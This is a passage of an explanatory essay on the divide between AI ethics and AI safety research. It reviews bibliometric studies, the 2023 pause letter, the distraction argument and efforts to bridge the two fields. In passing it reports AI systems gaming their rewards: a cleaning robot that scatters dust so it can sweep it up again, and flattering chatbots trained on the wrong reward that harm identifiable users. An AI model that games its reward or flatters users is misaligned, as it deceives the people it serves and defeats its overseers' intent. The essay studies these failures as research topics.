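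A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. *Engagement* is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. *Integration* is how far it combines the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted a score of 3 or 4 on either scale as high, which divided the papers into four groups.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
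|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage" with the substance of the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from omission, because any paper that doesn't mention the other field gets a 1 for engagement. That is true of 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

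Most of these papers had no reason to mention the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that disengaged papers tend to be narrow technical or empirical studies. Their safety papers include a lot of general work on machine learning, such as methods for coping with noisy data, and a researcher who improves outlier detection without mentioning audits of bail decisions is not rejecting that work. The health-spending study would also count as disengaged if it were in the collection, but it predates the term *outer alignment*.

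The study does not measure how often papers in two other neighbouring fields discuss each other's positions, so 95.4% could be unusually high or ordinary.

The small groups are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rescored 272 papers by hand and measured agreement with the model's scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly reflect how persuasive the model's reasons were. They checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three small groups, but only 100 of the more than 3,000 it had classified as disengaged, so they could easily have missed some bridging papers.

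The difference in tone between the fields is more reliable. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright. One of the study's examples is the argument that people who worry about losing control of AI assume that it works, when many deployed systems do not.

Safety papers mention ethics research more often than ethics papers mention safety research, but usually only in passing. Safety researchers have less to gain from a dispute, since their field has recently been more prominent in public debate. Ethics researchers who think safety research is taking attention away from their work have more reason to object.

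### Where wrong targets fit in

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also listed the risks that each field studies, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and looked for overlap. They found that both fields are concerned about uninterpretable models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, changes in the data a system receives after its release, and wrongly specified requirements. The last of these includes some of the problems with proxy targets.

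However, the two lists would put the same mistake in different places, because the ethics list sorts risks mostly by the harm people suffer and the safety list mostly by what went wrong in the system. A paper on the health-care algorithm would probably go under "bias in automated decision-making", the most common risk on either list, with 843 uses. A paper on a robot that scatters dust to sweep it up again would go under "reward hacking and specification gaming", with 97. The closest entry to this on the ethics list is "incorrect value encoding", with 195 uses, and that list has no entry for a badly chosen label.

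One of the two researchers assigned these categories from titles and abstracts alone, and nobody checked the results independently. An abstract that reports racial bias won't always mention that the label caused it, so the study probably undercounts the problem the two fields most clearly share.

The papers' topics give stronger evidence that choosing a target is common ground. About 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones deal with learning people's preferences or designing rewards, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Moral reasoning is the subject of about 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, and 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers is about making models robust to attack, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers. When people from the two fields discuss each other's work, favorably or not,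 the subject is often what a system should be trained to pursue and who gets to decide.

Both fields are also concerned with validity, or whether tests of AI systems measure what they claim to. This is the most common theme in both fields among papers from the three small groups, appearing in about three-quarters of them. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. A safety paper warns that a tool built to detect whether a language model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Both would be failures of construct validity in Jacobs and Wallach's sense. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call a joint account of such evidence the largest opportunity for bridging the fields.

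### Different diagnoses

One explanation is that the two fields disagree about why AI systems fail. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas AI ethics researchers attribute it to social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. Safety researchers then ask how to make a system pursue the intended objective, while ethics researchers ask whose objective it was.

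The health-care algorithm fits both descriptions, because spending was the wrong label and unequal access to care made it wrong. But the two diagnoses lead to different remedies. A better label would admit more Black patients to the programme, but it would not help anyone reach a clinic or get time off work for an appointment.

In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) connects disputes in responsible AI to an older dispute between functionalism and constructivism. Functionalists try to understand a system through what it does, while constructivists hold that people create meaning together in a particular society. Johnson criticises functionalist benchmarks for treating a model as an isolated predictor, and wants evaluators to study it along with the people and institutions around it.

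A difference like this could well make collaboration harder. A researcher who wants a number to optimise will struggle to design an experiment with one who thinks the number obscures a political choice.

But the researchers don't divide as neatly as the diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues studied racial bias and blamed the label, while LaCroix writes about alignment and asks whose goals count. If the fields were separated mainly by disagreement, we would expect them to argue, but the 32 confrontational papers are less than 1% of the total. There is more arguing in newspapers, open letters and social media, which the study leaves out, though most researchers in both fields seem not to take part.

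### Separate conferences, money and training

A more mundane explanation is that the two groups of researchers seldom meet. They attend different conferences, rely on different funders and train in different places.

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, the sociologist Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so that the same networks recruit people, teach them what to worry about and judge their work. They also found that ideas from effective altruism were fundamental to the field.

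Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members give high priority to preventing human extinction, because that would protect every future generation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to the movement, was an important early funder of alignment research, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Ethics research has other funders. Timnit Gebru, for instance, set up the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

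Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. She says Google fired her in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, while the company said she had resigned. In a 2022 article for *Wired*, she argued that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. In 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres traced part of the movement's thinking about advanced AI to eugenics.

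People who accept that history would see working with safety researchers as lending them respectability. But the history of an idea does not show whether it is correct. Reward hacking occurs in experiments regardless of what its discoverers believed about future generations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also consider it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. They add that sociologists have studied safety researchers only partially and ethics researchers hardly at all. We therefore know much less about how money and recruitment shaped ethics research than about how they shaped safety research.

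Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and which of them governments consult as experts. A doctoral student in fairness and one in alignment could spend five years on the same problem, using the same mathematics, without reading any of the same papers.

The two fields' separate institutions may be a result of their different interests, not the cause of the separation. Co-authorship networks can't settle this, although Roytburg and Miller conclude from the overlap in subject matter that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. The paper on feeds by Partnership on AI staff and alignment researchers gives their conclusion some support, since it came from an organisation that already worked with several communities. Feeds were also a convenient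 subject, because critics of social media were already alarmed about them and alignment researchers already used them as an example.

### The pause letter

The fields also disagree about which harms deserve attention first. The disagreement sharpened in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. One of the letter's questions was whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation to machines that might eventually replace them.

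The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to support its opening claim that AI could pose serious risks. Gebru had written the paper with the linguist Emily Bender and two others, and had left Google over it. The paper was about the environmental harm of large language models, the prejudices in their training data and the danger that readers would mistake fluent text for understanding.

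The four authors objected within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. But they wrote that the letter spread fear and hype about imaginary powerful minds and ignored existing harms, including worker exploitation, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They attributed these harms to the choices of people and companies, and called for regulation.

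Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the moratorium proposed in a 2023 letter as evidence that the two communities share a basic criticism of unrestrained AI. They give no figures for that support, and the reply from Gebru, Bender and their colleagues shows that the letter divided the communities at least as much as it united them. Both sides wanted companies to be accountable but disagreed about what for.

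The confrontational papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection make similar complaints. Misleading claims about AI's capabilities or safety are a topic in 31% of them, but in only 10% of the bridging papers and 6% of the coexistence papers. The exploitation of workers comes up in 16% of the confrontational papers and in almost none of the others. There are only 32 confrontational papers, so 16% is just five papers, and this evidence is suggestive at best.

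Critics of safety research add that warnings about very powerful AI are good advertising for the companies that sell it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which did not ease this suspicion. The executives' motives are hard to establish from outside, and a company could sincerely believe in a danger and also benefit from talking about it.

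### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint that speculation about extinction draws resources away from present harms is often called the distraction argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested one version of it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate problems such as bias, or as beneficial, and then said how worried they were about different risks. People who had read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

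These experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes the public forget about discrimination, but they measured what people said soon after reading headlines. People can worry about two things at once, whereas the distraction argument, as Roytburg and Miller summarise it, is also about talent and funding, which are limited. If a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI a year and holds six on the loss of control, it has four left for everything else, however worried its members are about bias.

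Showing that alignment research took money from fairness research requires knowing where that money would otherwise have gone. A donor who became interested in AI through effective altruism might have paid for mosquito nets if alignment research had not existed, in which case fairness research lost nothing. But staff at a government institute with a fixed budget do have to choose between auditing hiring software and testing whether a model can help make weapons.

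Roytburg and Miller cite the first International AI Safety Report, which a group led by Bengio published in January 2025, as evidence that the division has reached policy. They say it concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. But the report has a section on bias, and others on privacy, jobs, copyright and the environment. It is a better example of what a joint agenda might look like than of one side crowding out the other.

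Safety researchers and engineers in turn complain that ethics researchers' recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusion, are often too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It may be fair to some statements of principle, but it doesn't fit the research on proxy targets. The new label for the health score and the rule for filtering police records were both specific enough to put into software, and many alignment proposals from the same years were much less specific.

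### Attempts to join the fields

People have been trying to bring the fields together for most of the time they have existed. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the University of Cambridge, called the division between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake and urged people on both sides to look for connections. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in a paper for an ethics conference in 2020. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate matters:

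- whether the research is about present systems or much more capable ones
- whether the effects will be felt soon or far in the future
- how certain the effects are
- how extreme they would be

Proxy targets show why the distinction is useful. The health-care algorithm was an ordinary model that caused immediate, well-documented harm. Social-media feeds also already exist, but any effect they have in making politics angrier is much less certain and may take decades. Calling the first problem "ethics" and the second "safety" leaves it unclear which of the four differences is meant.

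Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose to redefine AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. Under the new definition, the health-spending study would fully count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect funders and governments would then compare projects by how much harm they prevent.

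Their reasoning is persuasive as a criticism of how safety researchers use the term, but it is less clear whether it would help the two groups work together. Ethics researchers might see a shared name as an attempt to absorb them into the other field, and some would say that their subject is justice, which is more than preventing harm. A shared name also doesn't resolve the disagreement about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against an injustice that is certain.

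The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, includes both safety and ethics in its name. Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at its second conference in 2026, praise the association but note that its call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like it to set up sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.

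They also propose tests that a model can pass only by meeting both fields' standards, for example by resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups equally. The standards can conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research finding that methods for reducing toxic language in chatbots can bias them against marginalised groups. A company that tested only for toxic language would miss the bias and count the change as an improvement.

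Each field could fairly easily use some of the other's work on proxy targets. A chatbot developer could apply Coston's test for predicting the wrong thing to a reward model, with expert judgements of quality as the permissible outcome and agreement with the user as the impermissible one. The method would need adjusting, because agreeing with the user is sometimes correct. In the other direction, a company that retrains its feed every week could borrow from research on over-optimisation by keeping a second measure of users' satisfaction out of the training and checking when it starts to fall.

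### Reasons to stay apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour connecting only the research problems of the two fields, and accept that merging the communities or their philosophies might be neither possible nor desirable. Separate groups can pursue different ideas without compromising on a common agenda. Confrontation can also be useful because it forces people to say what they count as evidence and whose opinion they treat as authoritative.

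The history of proxy targets gives some support to the idea that the separation was useful. Researchers in each field noticed things that those in the other had little reason to look for, and if they had shared a conference from the beginning, one approach might have crowded out the other. When two groups reach a similar conclusion by different routes, outsiders also have more reason to believe it.

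The separation also has drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it encourages researchers to reinvent each other's concepts, and that neither field may address problems that belong to both. For example, reading Barocas and Selbst on target variables might have led Amodei and colleagues to think earlier about who suffers from a bad objective, though it would not have helped them solve reward hacking.

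Superficial cooperation is also risky. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that one side could use the other's language as cover without changing what it does. An AI company might cite its alignment team when someone asks about discrimination, or publish a fairness audit when someone asks whether it can control its most powerful models. Outside critics are better placed to notice this than partners in a joint project, especially if the company funds the project.

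### Signs of change

Neither study can show whether relations between the two fields changed in 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller had only part of that year's conferences. Until then, the language of the two fields had been growing more similar, mostly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers' use of the same AI writing tools may explain some of this.

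The evidence from 2026 itself is thin. FAccT published LaCroix's paper and the research on chatbot users' delusions, and IASEAI held its second conference.

Chatbots may bring AI ethics and alignment research closer together than any proposal to unite them has. A flattering chatbot is a textbook case of a system trained on the wrong reward, and it also harms identifiable people now, some of whose families are suing the company that made it. Researchers from either field can study it without first agreeing about extinction. The same was true of recommender feeds, but they led only a small group of researchers to move between the fields.
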